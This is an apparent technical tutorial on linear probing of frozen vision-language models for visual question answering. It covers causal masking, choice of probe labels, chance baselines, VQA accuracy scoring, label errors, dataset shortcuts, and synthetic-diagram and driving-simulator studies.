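# Probing frozen vision-language models on visual question answering: methods and pitfalls

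## How these models answer questions about images, and what a probe measures

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about a picture, such as what colour a traffic light is or how many people are standing at a bus stop. Most systems that do this today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and produce text. Scoring a model's answers measures how often it is right, but gives much less information about why it gets a question wrong. A model that calls a red light green may have lost the colour information early in its processing, or it may have kept that information internally and still produced the wrong word.

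Probing is a way to study what a model computes internally. A researcher runs the model on many images and questions, records the vectors of numbers it produces along the way, and trains a small classifier, called the probe, to predict a label such as "red" or "green" from those vectors. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change during the study. If the probe does well on images it was not trained on, the label was in some sense available in the vectors. Most of the method's pitfalls come from reading too much into this result.

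### From the picture to the answer

Take a street photograph and the question "What colour is the traffic light?" Most current VLMs have the design that Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, describe: a vision encoder, a language model, and an adapter between them, which many researchers call the projector. The vision encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The projector then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's own input vectors. The results are the image tokens. (A token is one unit of the language model's input. In text it is a word or a piece of a word.)

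The number of image tokens depends on the model and the size of the picture. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a study of spatial questions about rendered scenes, reports that each image token in Qwen3-VL, a family of models with public weights, covers 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 768 by 768 pixels therefore becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, and a distant traffic light might fill two or three of them.

The question's tokens usually follow the image tokens, and the whole sequence passes through the language model's layers, which process it one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention first gives each position a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A prompt of 600 tokens in a model with 36 layers produces 21,600 hidden states, each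 with perhaps a few thousand entries.

After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of the prompt's last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "red" has the highest probability, the model answers "red". For a longer answer, it appends each new token to the sequence and repeats the process.

Real models differ from this outline in places. For example, Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so visual information enters at more than one layer.

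One rule of the language model matters a great deal for probing. Attention is subject to a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the notation of Kaduri and colleagues, the model adds a term M[p, q] to the attention score between position p and position q, with

M[p, q] = 0 if q ≤ p, and −∞ otherwise.

An attention score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so no information passes from later tokens to earlier ones. When the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the traffic light or the pavement. They can encode that something in this cell is red, but not that "yes" is the answer to "Is the light red?", because the question comes later.

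In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained probes to predict the yes-or-no answers to questions about document images, with the image placed before the question. Probes on the image tokens mostly stayed close to 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, while probes on the last token usually did best. One explanation they offer is the order of image and question. Another is that they averaged all the image tokens into a single vector, which may have diluted local details.

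Putting the text before the image changes what the image tokens contain. In one experiment, *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed a task description before the image and used a probe on each object's image tokens to predict whether the task referred to that object. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. When the text was empty or described objects without setting a task, the same kind of probe stayed at chance in every layer. Probes on image tokens therefore measure different things depending on whether a study puts the image before or after the question, even if the model and images are the same.

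Information about the colour of the light has to get from the image tokens to the last token, but it need not go directly. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2, a 76-billion-parameter model, to describe 80 photographs, and blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens. They then compared the objects in each new description with those in the original one, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the score was still 0.4. When the prompt could not attend to the image, the score fell to 0. This suggests that the prompt's text tokens carry part of the model's information about the image.

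### The linear probe

The idea of the probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. The standard version is linear, and its prediction is

ŷ = argmax(Wh + b).

Here h is a hidden state with d entries. W is a table of weights with one row for each class and d columns, and b holds one constant per class. The score for a class is the sum of the entries of h, weighted by that class's row of W, plus the class's constant. "Argmax" picks the class with the highest score.

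For example, suppose h = (2, −1), the row of W for "red" is (1, −0.5), the row for "green" is (−1, 0.5), and b is zero. Red scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and green scores −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so the probe predicts red. Real probes work the same way but are larger. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses four answer letters and hidden states with 2,048 entries, so W contains 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 weights.

During training, a function called softmax converts each item's scores into probabilities, and an optimiser adjusts W and b to make the correct label more probable. The VLM's weights do not change. Alain and Bengio note that training the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer they want to examine, and often for each position too.

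A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set, so researchers judge it by its score on held-out items. They commonly split the data into three parts. *EgoArgus* (2026), which probes four VLMs on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about videos, uses 60% of them for training, 20% for validation (choosing the best version of the probe) and 20% for the final test. With only 200 test items and four options each, random guessing would score between about 19% and 31% most of the time, so a probe's score of 30% would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

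The chance level is the accuracy a probe would get by guessing. With K equally common classes it is 1/K, or 50% for two classes and 12.5% for eight. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses simple diagrams in which a node can have any of eight colours and an arrow can have either of two directions. A probe accuracy of 50% would be well above chance for colour but no better than chance for direction.

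When some classes are more common than others, 1/K is too low a baseline. In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2020) had probes predict which of six ranges the number of objects in a photograph fell into. Guessing at random would be right 16.7% of the time, but most photographs fell into the lowest range, so always naming that range was right 60.5% of the time. The best probe reached 68.3%, which is far above 16.7% but only modestly above 60.5%. Similarly, if 70% of the traffic lights in a set of photographs were red, always answering "red" would be right 70% of the time.

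### What a high score and a low score mean

Suppose that a probe on the last token names the colour of the traffic light in 95% of held-out photographs, with the colours equally common. This shows that the hidden state contains the colour in a form that a simple rule, a weighted sum per colour, can read. Colour is often readable very early in the model. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that probes at the projector's output detected whether a given colour occurred in new pictures with at least 99.6% accuracy in a Qwen, an InternVL and a Gemma model. Detecting red somewhere in a picture is easier than naming the colour of one particular object, because any red object, such as a car, is enough.

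The 95% result would not show that the model uses the colour when it answers. The researcher chose the label and fitted W, and the model's later layers may not compute the same weighted sums. Testing whether the model uses the colour requires a further experiment. For example, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds the probe's weights to the model's activations and checks whether the model's description of the image changes.

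It would not show that the colour came from the image, either. The last token also carries the question, and questions give answers away. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, illustrate this with "What color is the banana?", to which "yellow" is a good reply with no picture at all. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues ran into the problem with a probe that had to detect whether someone had altered the caption of a photograph. Vectors from BERT, a model that processes only text, gave 81.6%, and the best combination of image and text vectors gave 77.6%. (BERT had also helped to select the altered captions, so its figure is hard to interpret, but the picture was plainly not doing much of the work.)

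Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers still reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A probe may therefore succeed because the label is easy to recover from the input, even if the model never learned to represent it.

Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a label that a probe cannot easily extract from an early layer may still be there in a more complex form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Later layers of an image classifier therefore cannot add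 information about the picture. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the class became easier for a linear rule to extract.

Yoshida and colleagues probed single patches in the vision encoder of a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, for properties of the line between two named nodes in a diagram. Accuracy stayed near chance at every layer, yet the model answered questions about the line's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Everything the model received from the picture had passed through the encoder, so the colour information must have been there. The linear probe missed it, presumably because it was spread over several patches or encoded nonlinearly. Yoshida and colleagues raise both possibilities for any failed linear probe. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that a poor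 choice of classifier can also make a probe miss information that is present.

### From image classifiers to open-weight VLMs

Researchers were probing models that combine images and text before today's VLMs were common. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues worked with three frozen models that turn a photograph and its caption into vectors. In naming the kind of object in the photograph, joining the two vectors raised accuracy by 3.8 to 11.9 percentage points over the better single vector, so each held information that the other lacked. By then, other researchers were building transformers that process both images and text. Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, divide these transformers into single-stream models, which merge image and text at the start, and dual-stream models, which first process them separately. They cite probing work from 2022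 that found such models had difficulty with position and size.

Generative VLMs came from connecting a vision encoder to an existing large language model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) names Frozen (2021) as one of the first, followed by the BLIP models and LLaVA, and later by Qwen, Pixtral and Molmo. With these models, researchers can test both the probe and the model on the same question, and much recent work does so.

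All of it depends on access to hidden states. A company that sells a closed model through an interface returns text, so researchers outside the company work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In practice that has meant fairly small ones:

| Study (2026) | Models probed, with billions of parameters | What the probes predict |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoArgus* | Qwen3.5 (2), InternVL3.5 (4), Cosmos-Reason2 (8), Molmo2 (8) | the model's own preference among four answers |
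| Dan | Qwen3-VL (4 and 8) | where objects stand in a scene |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Qwen3-VL (8), Qwen2.5-VL (7), LLaVA-1.5 (7), Gemma3 (4) | colours, shapes and connections in diagrams |
| Kawasaki and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL (32), Gemma3 (27), LLaVA-NeXT (13) | yes-or-no answers about documents |

It is not known whether findings from these models carry over to the strongest closed ones, and there is some reason to doubt it. Dan gave the same rendered scenes to both kinds. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged 76 to 86% of the statements correctly, depending on the model and the difficulty. The two Qwen3-VL models judged 62 and 63% correctly on the medium level. When asked to draw the scene from above, all five models squashed its depth. The closed models kept between 0.61 and 0.83 of the true ratio of depth to width, while the open ones kept 0.25 and 0.31. Dan also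 probed the Qwen models and found that the depth of the objects could be read from inside them. It is reasonable to guess that the same is true of the three closed models, but nobody outside the companies can check this with a probe.

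## Deciding what the probe should predict

The label a researcher trains a probe to predict determines what a high score means. Suppose a photograph shows five apples, the question is "How many apples are there?", and the model answers "four". At least five labels fit this item. Training on each would produce a different probe from the same hidden states and support a different claim.

| Label | Value here | What a high score on held-out items supports |
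|---|---|---|
| A visual fact about the image | five apples | The hidden states contain the number of apples |
| The correct answer to the question | "five" | The hidden states contain enough to answer the question |
| The answer the model gives | "four" | The model's answer is readable at this layer |
| Whether that answer is right | wrong | The hidden states differ between right and wrong answers |
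| Whether the image can answer the question | yes | The hidden states differ between answerable and unanswerable questions |

The visual fact and the correct answer are the same here only because the question asks for the fact directly. If the question were "Are there more than four apples?", the number of apples would still be five, but the correct answer would be "yes". Image tokens that come before the question cannot attend to it under the causal mask, so they can encode the number but not the "yes".

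The last label would change to "no" if a closed bag hid the apples. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) give another example in *Making the V in VQA Matter*: "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only for a picture with a woman in it. Researchers can also build labels from a comparison, such as whether the model's answer changes when they remove the image.

Suppose the model answers "four" for the photograph of five apples, and a probe outputs "five". If the researcher trained the probe on true counts, and it does well on other photographs the model miscounts, the right count was probably available inside the model but didn't reach the answer. A probe trained on the model's stated counts should instead output "four", which would show that the wrong answer was readable before the model produced it, but not whether the right count was there too. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in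 *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, train separate probes for the true count, the stated count and the presence of an error on the same hidden states.

These labels are easy to confuse when the model is usually right. If a model counts correctly in 90% of photographs, a probe that perfectly predicts the model's answers will score 90% against the true counts, but zero on the 10% of photographs the model gets wrong. A study that claims its probe decodes the true count should therefore report the probe's accuracy separately for the photographs the model got wrong.

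### The model's own answer as the label

*EgoArgus* clearly shows a probe succeeding while the model fails. Each question comes with a video, a dialogue and four options, A to D. In one of the five scenarios, the dialogue contradicts the video. For example, a user claims to have turned off a tap that is still running in the video. The probing experiment uses 200 items from each scenario.

To make the labels, the researchers took the model's logits for the four letters (a logit is a token's score before the softmax) and applied a softmax to those four alone. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, would give the soft label (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03). They then trained a linear probe at each layer to reproduce these numbers from the last token's hidden state. The training loss for one item is

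loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the model's probability for option k and qₖ is the probe's. The correct answer does not appear anywhere in this procedure.

In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, probe accuracy rose from 49.5% at layer 15 to 94.5% at layer 16. In the other three models, which have 36 layers, it jumped at layer 25, from between 60.0 and 69.5% to between 93.5 and 97.0%. Qwen3.5-2B chose the correct option on only 16% of the contradictory items, which is worse than guessing. The layer-16 probe predicted the model's answers with 100% accuracy in the same scenario (40 test items, going by the split), even though most of those answers were wrong.

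*EgoArgus* infers that VLMs form their preference among the answers late, in the middle to deep layers, and calls this a general phenomenon. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters are weak evidence for that. Part of the result also follows from the architecture. The model computes its logits from the last token's final hidden state, using little more than a rescaling and a weighted sum, so a linear probe near the end of the network should recover them almost perfectly. The location of the jump is more informative, but only about the preference among letters. Before layer 16 the model may already favour the content of one option without having linked it to a letter, and this probe would miss that.

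The probe cannot show whether the right answer was also present. When the researchers removed the misleading dialogue, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on the contradictory items rose from 16% to 57%, so the video often gave the model enough information to answer correctly. To find out whether that information stays readable when the dialogue is included, one would have to train a second probe with the correct option as its label.

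### The correct option as the label

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes to predict the correct option. They asked whether a VLM that answers a medical question wrongly lacks the relevant information or contains it but doesn't express it. They froze the models and trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer, using up to 1,000 labelled questions per dataset. They chose the best layer on separate validation items. For comparison, they prompted the same models without labelled examples and extracted the chosen option from the reply.

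The percentages below are accuracy on PATH-VQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about pathology images, and average accuracy across PATH-VQA and two other datasets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

| Model | PATH-VQA, prompting | PATH-VQA, probe | Average, prompting | Average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 62.8 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4B | 57.0 | 86.4 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.6 | 86.2 | 68.3 | 81.9 |
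| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61.2 | 85.8 | 73.4 | 84.6 |

Badly worded replies explain only a little of this gap. For three models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ignored the written reply and took the option with the highest probability as the answer. Mean accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes averaged 78.6%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is often the method used to get knowledge out of the model.

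This conclusion is open to doubt because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two models (trained their weights further) on each dataset's full training set and repeated the comparison. The probe still led, 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD. On PATH-VQA, where the original gap was widest, the fine-tuned models' own answers scored as well as the probe's. Much of that gap therefore seems to come from training on the labelled examples.

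The probes also did not learn to identify correct answers in general. A PATH-VQA probe on InternVL3-1B scored 82.2% on PATH-VQA but only about 57% on each of the other two datasets. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced every image with a black one and retrained the probes for two models, accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD was still 67 to 68%, compared with 75 to 84% with the real images.

### What a probe for "option B" can learn

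A linear probe that predicts the answer letter uses the same weights for option B in every question. B might be "four" in one question and "left lung" in the next. These answers have no visual content in common, so a direction in the hidden states that represents a number or an organ doesn't help the probe choose a letter. The probe can succeed if the model has already compared the options with the image and stored the position of the matching one, such as "second". It can also succeed through a shortcut, for instance if B is correct more often than the other letters.

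A low score for option letters is therefore weak evidence that the model missed something in the picture, because the correct letter depends on the order of the options. In the apple example, suppose the options are A three, B four, C five and D six. The correct label is C, and the model answers B. If the options are shuffled to A five, B six, C three and D four, the correct label becomes A, and a model whose answer is still "four" will choose D. The number of apples is five in both versions, so a probe trained on the number keeps the same target.

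Shuffling the options separately for each question makes every letter correct about equally often and removes any fixed link between letter and content. Asking the same question with the options in several orders also shows whether the model tends to pick a particular position. If it answers B both times in the example above, its answer has changed from "four" to "six".

Nourbakhsh and colleagues moved the correct option to first place in every question, then to last place. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% and then 0%, so the difference between the two accuracies measures position bias. With prompting, InternVL3-1B did 10.5 points better when the correct option came first, and LLaVA-V0-7B did 7.3 points better when it came last. With probes, the differences were 2.1 and 3.6 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that their original training data did not place the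 correct option evenly, so both methods could learn a preference for certain positions.

Yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem, but the probe may then be measuring something else. If "yes" is always option A, then B always means "no", and the probe can learn what questions answered "no" in that dataset have in common. This may be one reason for the large gains on PATH-VQA, where the probe beat prompting by 19 to 27 points across three models. On OmniMedVQA, a medical dataset with four options per question, it beat prompting by 19 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 4 points for each of the other two models. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

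To avoid letters altogether, one can show the model a single candidate answer and train the probe to predict whether it is correct. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried this on free-text answers, using the probe to pick the best of several that the model had generated. Accuracy rose from 9 to 13% for one model and from 15 to 19% for another. Each gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 100 test questions, which could easily be luck.

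### Turning free-text answers into labels

When people answer in their own words, they disagree. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected ten answers to each question from ten different people, and found an average of 2.7 distinct answers per question about real photographs. VQA v2, the larger dataset that Goyal and colleagues built from this one, also has ten answers per question. Both score a model's answer with the same rule:

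accuracy = min(matches / 3, 1),

where "matches" is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Before comparing, the scoring procedure puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and strips punctuation and articles.

Suppose a bowl partly hides one of the five apples. Six people answer "5", two answer "4", one answers "6" and one answers "several". The model's "four" becomes "4", has two matches and scores 2/3. The official evaluation is slightly stricter. Following the formula in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), it leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten scores. Leaving out one of the two people who said "4" gives 1/3, and leaving out anyone else gives 2/3, so the result is

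(2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6.

Under the standard VQA accuracy metric, an answer scores 0.3 if it matches one of the ten human answers, 0.6 if it matches two, 0.9 if it matches three, and 1 if it matches four or more. A model that miscounts the apples in an image therefore still scores 0.6 if two annotators gave the same wrong count. Labeling answers as right or wrong requires a threshold on this score, and a threshold of 0.5 would label that miscount as right.

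If the label is the answer itself, the simplest choice is the most common answer, here "5". This works badly when several answers are acceptable. Agrawal and colleagues mention "white", "tan" and "off-white" as possible correct answers to one question. If four people say "white" and three say each of the others, the label is "white", and a probe that predicts "tan" is marked wrong.

In *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017) kept the annotators' disagreement by using the accuracy rule's values as training targets. Their model, which won that year's VQA Challenge, gave each candidate answer its own score between 0 and 1. In the apples example, the targets would be 1 for "5", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "6". A probe can be trained the same way.

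Either way, the probe needs a fixed list of possible answers, called a closed vocabulary. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of all answers given. Teney and colleagues kept the 3,129 correct answers that occurred more than eight times, but about 7% of the training questions still had no correct answer on the list, so a probe with that vocabulary can never get them right. With hidden states of 4,096 entries, the probe would also have about 12.8 million weights, far more than the number of training examples in most probing studies. A narrower question with a handful of possible answers, such as Yoshida and colleagues' eight colours, avoids both problems.

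Labels that depend on the model's own answer are also difficult to assign, because current VLMs often reply in full sentences, which makes exact matching fail. Substring matching, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer, would accept "I can see 15 apples" when the answer is "5". In one example from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the correct answer is "no" and the model replies "yes", describing a "cartilaginous" tumour. Substring matching marks this reply as correct because "cartilaginous" contains "no". Matching whole words would prevent these errors, but it would still accept "There are four apples, not five" when the answer is "five".

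Another option is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the two answers agree. Such a judge can handle negation and synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful", which exact matching treats as different. Automatic similarity scores are risky for this purpose. Agrawal and colleagues rejected one kind because it often groups words like "left" and "right". But the language model's mistakes become label errors. For example, if it accepts too many wrong answers when replies are long, a probe for correctness may partly learn to predict length. Checking a few hundred of its decisions by hand is worthwhile before training a probe on them.

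### How label errors limit the score

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 90%. More generally, suppose a probe is truly right on a share a of the items, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels fall at random among K classes. The expected accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) · e / (K − 1).

If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a probe that is truly 95% accurate will score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a model whose own answers are truly 75% accurate will score 70%. The label errors therefore shrink the measured gap between probe and model from 20 points to 16.

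*SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about fire and smoke, reports that a manual check of 2,800 multiple-choice items found errors in 12.9% of them. If every error made the labeled answer wrong, a probe that answered every question correctly would score 87.1% on the uncorrected labels. Models scored 1.30 to 5.36 points higher on the corrected items than on the full benchmark, although the two sets of questions differ. In VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues paired each question with two similar images that were supposed to have different answers, but for about 9% of the questions the most common answer was the same for both images.

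Human agreement gives a rough ceiling for probe accuracy. Under the VQA accuracy rule, people in Agrawal and colleagues' study scored 95.77% on yes-or-no questions, 83.39% on number questions and 72.67% on the rest. A probe that scores 70% on that last group under the same rule is close to human performance.

Errors in a dataset's answer labels do the most damage when the probe predicts whether the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and 50 of the answer labels, spread at random, are wrong. About 45 of the wrong labels fall on questions the model answered correctly, which then count as mistakes, and the other 5 hide real mistakes. Of the resulting 140 apparent mistakes, 45 (32%) are label errors, although only 5% of all labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that label errors in vision benchmarks are more common among the items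 that models fail. It also provides annotator-disagreement flags for all 214,354 validation questions in VQA v2, which researchers can use to set aside doubtful items.

Rechecking only the model's apparent mistakes misses wrong labels that agree with the model. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. In the subset where the absent objects are chosen at random, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models with the new labels. The old labels had counted about half of those mistakes as correct, so finding them required rechecking answers that had seemed right.

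## Choosing images and questions, and splitting the data

A probe will use anything in the hidden states that predicts the label in its training data. If most photographs of red traffic lights show a dark sky, a probe for "red" can score well by detecting the dark sky. The choice of images and questions determines which such shortcuts exist, and the split between training and test items determines whether the test score reveals them.

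### What each kind of data controls

VQA v2 combines photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a large image collection, with questions that people wrote about them. The task is close to how people use VLMs, but the researcher controls very little. The dataset's paired photographs make the answer harder to guess from the question's wording, but lighting, background and neighbouring objects can still vary together with the answer. For a question like "What colour is the bus?", VQA v2 also doesn't give the position of the bus, so the researcher does not know which image tokens cover it.

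Hudson and Manning's GQA dataset (2019) uses questions that a program generated from existing annotations. For each photograph, annotators had listed the objects and their positions, attributes and relations. Researchers can therefore look up where an object such as a bus is in the photograph, and can collect thousands of questions with the same wording.

Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW) marks attributes such as "wooden" or "wet" as present or absent for individual objects, and contains no questions. It has about 927,000 labels for 261,000 objects, so the average object has labels for three or four of the 620 attributes. A missing label does not mean that the attribute is absent, so treating missing labels as negatives would introduce many errors into the training data.

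Synthetic images give the most control, because the program that draws them also supplies the labels. CLEVR contains rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with a full description of each scene. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) used it to build probing sets for basic visual concepts. Other researchers draw their own images to fit their question, as in the two studies at the bottom of this table.

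| Data | Images | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | photographs | about 1.1 million questions on 205,000 images | ten free-text answers per question |
| GQA | photographs | about 22 million questions on 113,000 images (1.7 million in the balanced version) | one answer per question, generated from annotations |
| VAW | photographs | about 261,000 objects in 72,000 images | 620 attributes, present or absent |
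| CLEVR | rendered shapes | about 1 million questions on 100,000 images | one answer per question, plus every object's properties |
| Yoshida and colleagues | drawn diagrams | 100 per class and type of layout | 11 properties with two to eight classes each |
| *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* | simulated streets | 500 per class and distance | presence, count, position and orientation |

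Some of the photographic datasets share images. GQA and VAW both use photographs from Visual Genome, which overlaps with COCO, the source of VQA v2's images. A probe trained on VAW and tested on VQA v2 may therefore be tested on some of the photographs it was trained on.

Photographs can also differ between classes in unintended ways. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five benchmarks that label requests about pictures as safe or unsafe. They reduced each picture to statistics of a coarse grid of colours and trained a linear classifier on those alone, without any VLM. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive item above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.989 on one benchmark and 1.000 on another. A probe could therefore get a near-perfect score on these two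 benchmarks from overall colour. This check takes little compute and is worth running on any set of photographs before using them to probe a model.

### The synthetic-diagram study

Yoshida and colleagues drew their own images, partly to avoid the shortcuts in natural ones. Each diagram has five nodes, which are coloured shapes with a letter on them, and arrows between some of the nodes. The researchers probed 11 properties, which they call aspects:

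- Four concern a single node, A: its colour, its shape, and how many arrows enter and leave it.
- Five concern nodes A and B together: whether an arrow connects them, its colour, whether it is solid or dashed, which way it points, and whether a path leads from A to B through a third node.
- Two are counts over the whole diagram: the number of arrows, and the number of nodes with the letter A.

Each class of each aspect has 100 diagrams, so the classes are equally common. In the training diagrams, the nodes are in random positions. The test diagrams come in several sets, and each node keeps the same position throughout a set. Within a set, a given patch always shows the same thing, such as node A or background, so the researchers could measure the probe's accuracy patch by patch. The test layouts did not occur in training, so memorising positions would not help the probe.

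In a pilot, the probes had suspiciously high accuracy, reaching 100% on some patches. The node-colour probe was just predicting the colour of the patch. In a fixed layout, some patches always lie on node A, so a probe on those patches can always get the right answer from the local colour without identifying the node.

Random layouts in training do not prevent this. Take a patch that lies on one of the five nodes, and assume that the nodes' colours are independent. The patch belongs to node A one time in five, and another node has A's colour one time in eight, so naming the local colour is right

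1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8 = 30%

of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so training rewards the shortcut.

The researchers then added an equal number of training diagrams in which the target node or arrow did not exist, labelled "not present". With these included, a probe that detects only colour does best in training by answering "not present" for every coloured patch. That answer is right about half the time in training, compared with about 15% for naming the local colour, but it is always wrong in the test, where node A exists. To do well in the test, the probe must use evidence that the patch belongs to node A. The added diagrams removed the colour shortcut. In a later check with node A on the left of the diagram, the accurate patches were also on the left.

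The same remedy should work for photographs. A probe for the colour of the bus would need training photographs that show red cars and white vans but no bus, labelled "no bus".

Probes trained on the corrected data could read different aspects in different places. The table lists five of these aspects for Qwen3-VL-8B, along with the accuracy of the model's own answers.

| Aspect | Chance (%) | Model's answers (%) | Where a linear probe did best |
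|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | image patches around node A |
| Number of arrows | 20.0 | 83.8 | nearly all image patches, including blank background |
| Colour of the arrow between A and B | 12.5 | 80.6 | question tokens that name the nodes |
| Direction of that arrow | 50.0 | 53.9 | question tokens that name the nodes |
| Path from A to B through a third node | 50.0 | 55.9 | question tokens, but only slightly above chance |

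The arrow's direction is the most interesting case. The model's answers were barely better than guessing, while a probe on the question tokens could read the direction. Since the question comes after the image, these tokens can collect information from several patches, which may be why a probe on them succeeds where single patches fail. (The researchers count any accuracy above chance as a success and look at many positions, so the weak result for paths could partly be luck.)

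Fine-tuning the language model on 4,900 new diagrams, without changing the vision encoder, raised accuracy on direction from 53.9% to 70.8%. Because the encoder's output had not changed, this supports the view that it already contained information about the direction of the arrows.

The model's answers were scored by substring matching, and the labels for whether an arrow or path exists are "exist" and "not exist". The reply "not exist" contains both labels, so it would always count as correct unless this case was handled separately. That could inflate the model's 81.2% score on whether an arrow exists, and its score on paths.

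Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model's accuracy depends on the patches where the probe did well. They took every patch where the probe's accuracy was above chance and replaced its hidden state with the average over all images and positions. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen patches. The table shows how many more points the model's accuracy fell when they replaced the above-chance patches than when they replaced the random ones.

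| Layer of the intervention | Shape of node A | Colour of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 14 | 46.7 | 4.8 |
| Vision encoder, layer 27 | 55.7 | 32.9 |
| Language model, layer 0 | 52.0 | 28.8 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 10.4 | 30.7 |
| Language model, layer 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By layer 35, replacing the image tokens no longer mattered, presumably because later tokens already held the relevant information. For the arrow's direction, the difference was under two points at every layer. We can learn little from this, because the model's accuracy was already near 50% and could hardly fall further. For the number of arrows, the probe scored above chance on almost every patch, so the probe's patches and the control patches were the same. When the researchers repeated that test with only the better half of the patches, accuracy fell 15 to 22 points more than with random patches,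 except at layer 35.

These results show that the model relies on the patches the probe singled out, but not that it uses the same weighted sum as the probe. Replacing a hidden state erases everything at that position, and randomly chosen patches often show blank background, so one would expect a large difference for node A's shape even if the model did not use that sum.

The researchers repeated the study on flowcharts with ordinary text labels. The model again answered at chance on direction (50.0%), and the probes were above chance for all ten aspects they tested. This time the probes could read even arrow properties from single patches in the vision encoder. However, for aspects of a node or a pair of nodes, the training images were all edited versions of ten flowcharts and the test images were versions of one, so even hundreds of these images are weak evidence about flowcharts in general.

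### Image pairs and the driving study

Another way to remove shortcuts is to make images that are identical except for the property under study. If two pictures of a street differ only in whether a pedestrian is there, the weather, the buildings and the time of day cannot predict the label. Researchers call such images counterfactual pairs, or counterfactual sets if there are more than two versions.

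*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* made them with CARLA, a driving simulator. The study covers four concepts, with two versions of each:

| Concept | First version | Second version | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | pedestrian | traffic barrel | yes, no |
| Count | pedestrians | traffic barrels | 0 to 4 |
| Position | which of a truck's blinkers is on | side of the road on which a pedestrian walks | left, right |
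| Orientation | direction in which a pedestrian walks | direction in which a bicycle moves | left, right |

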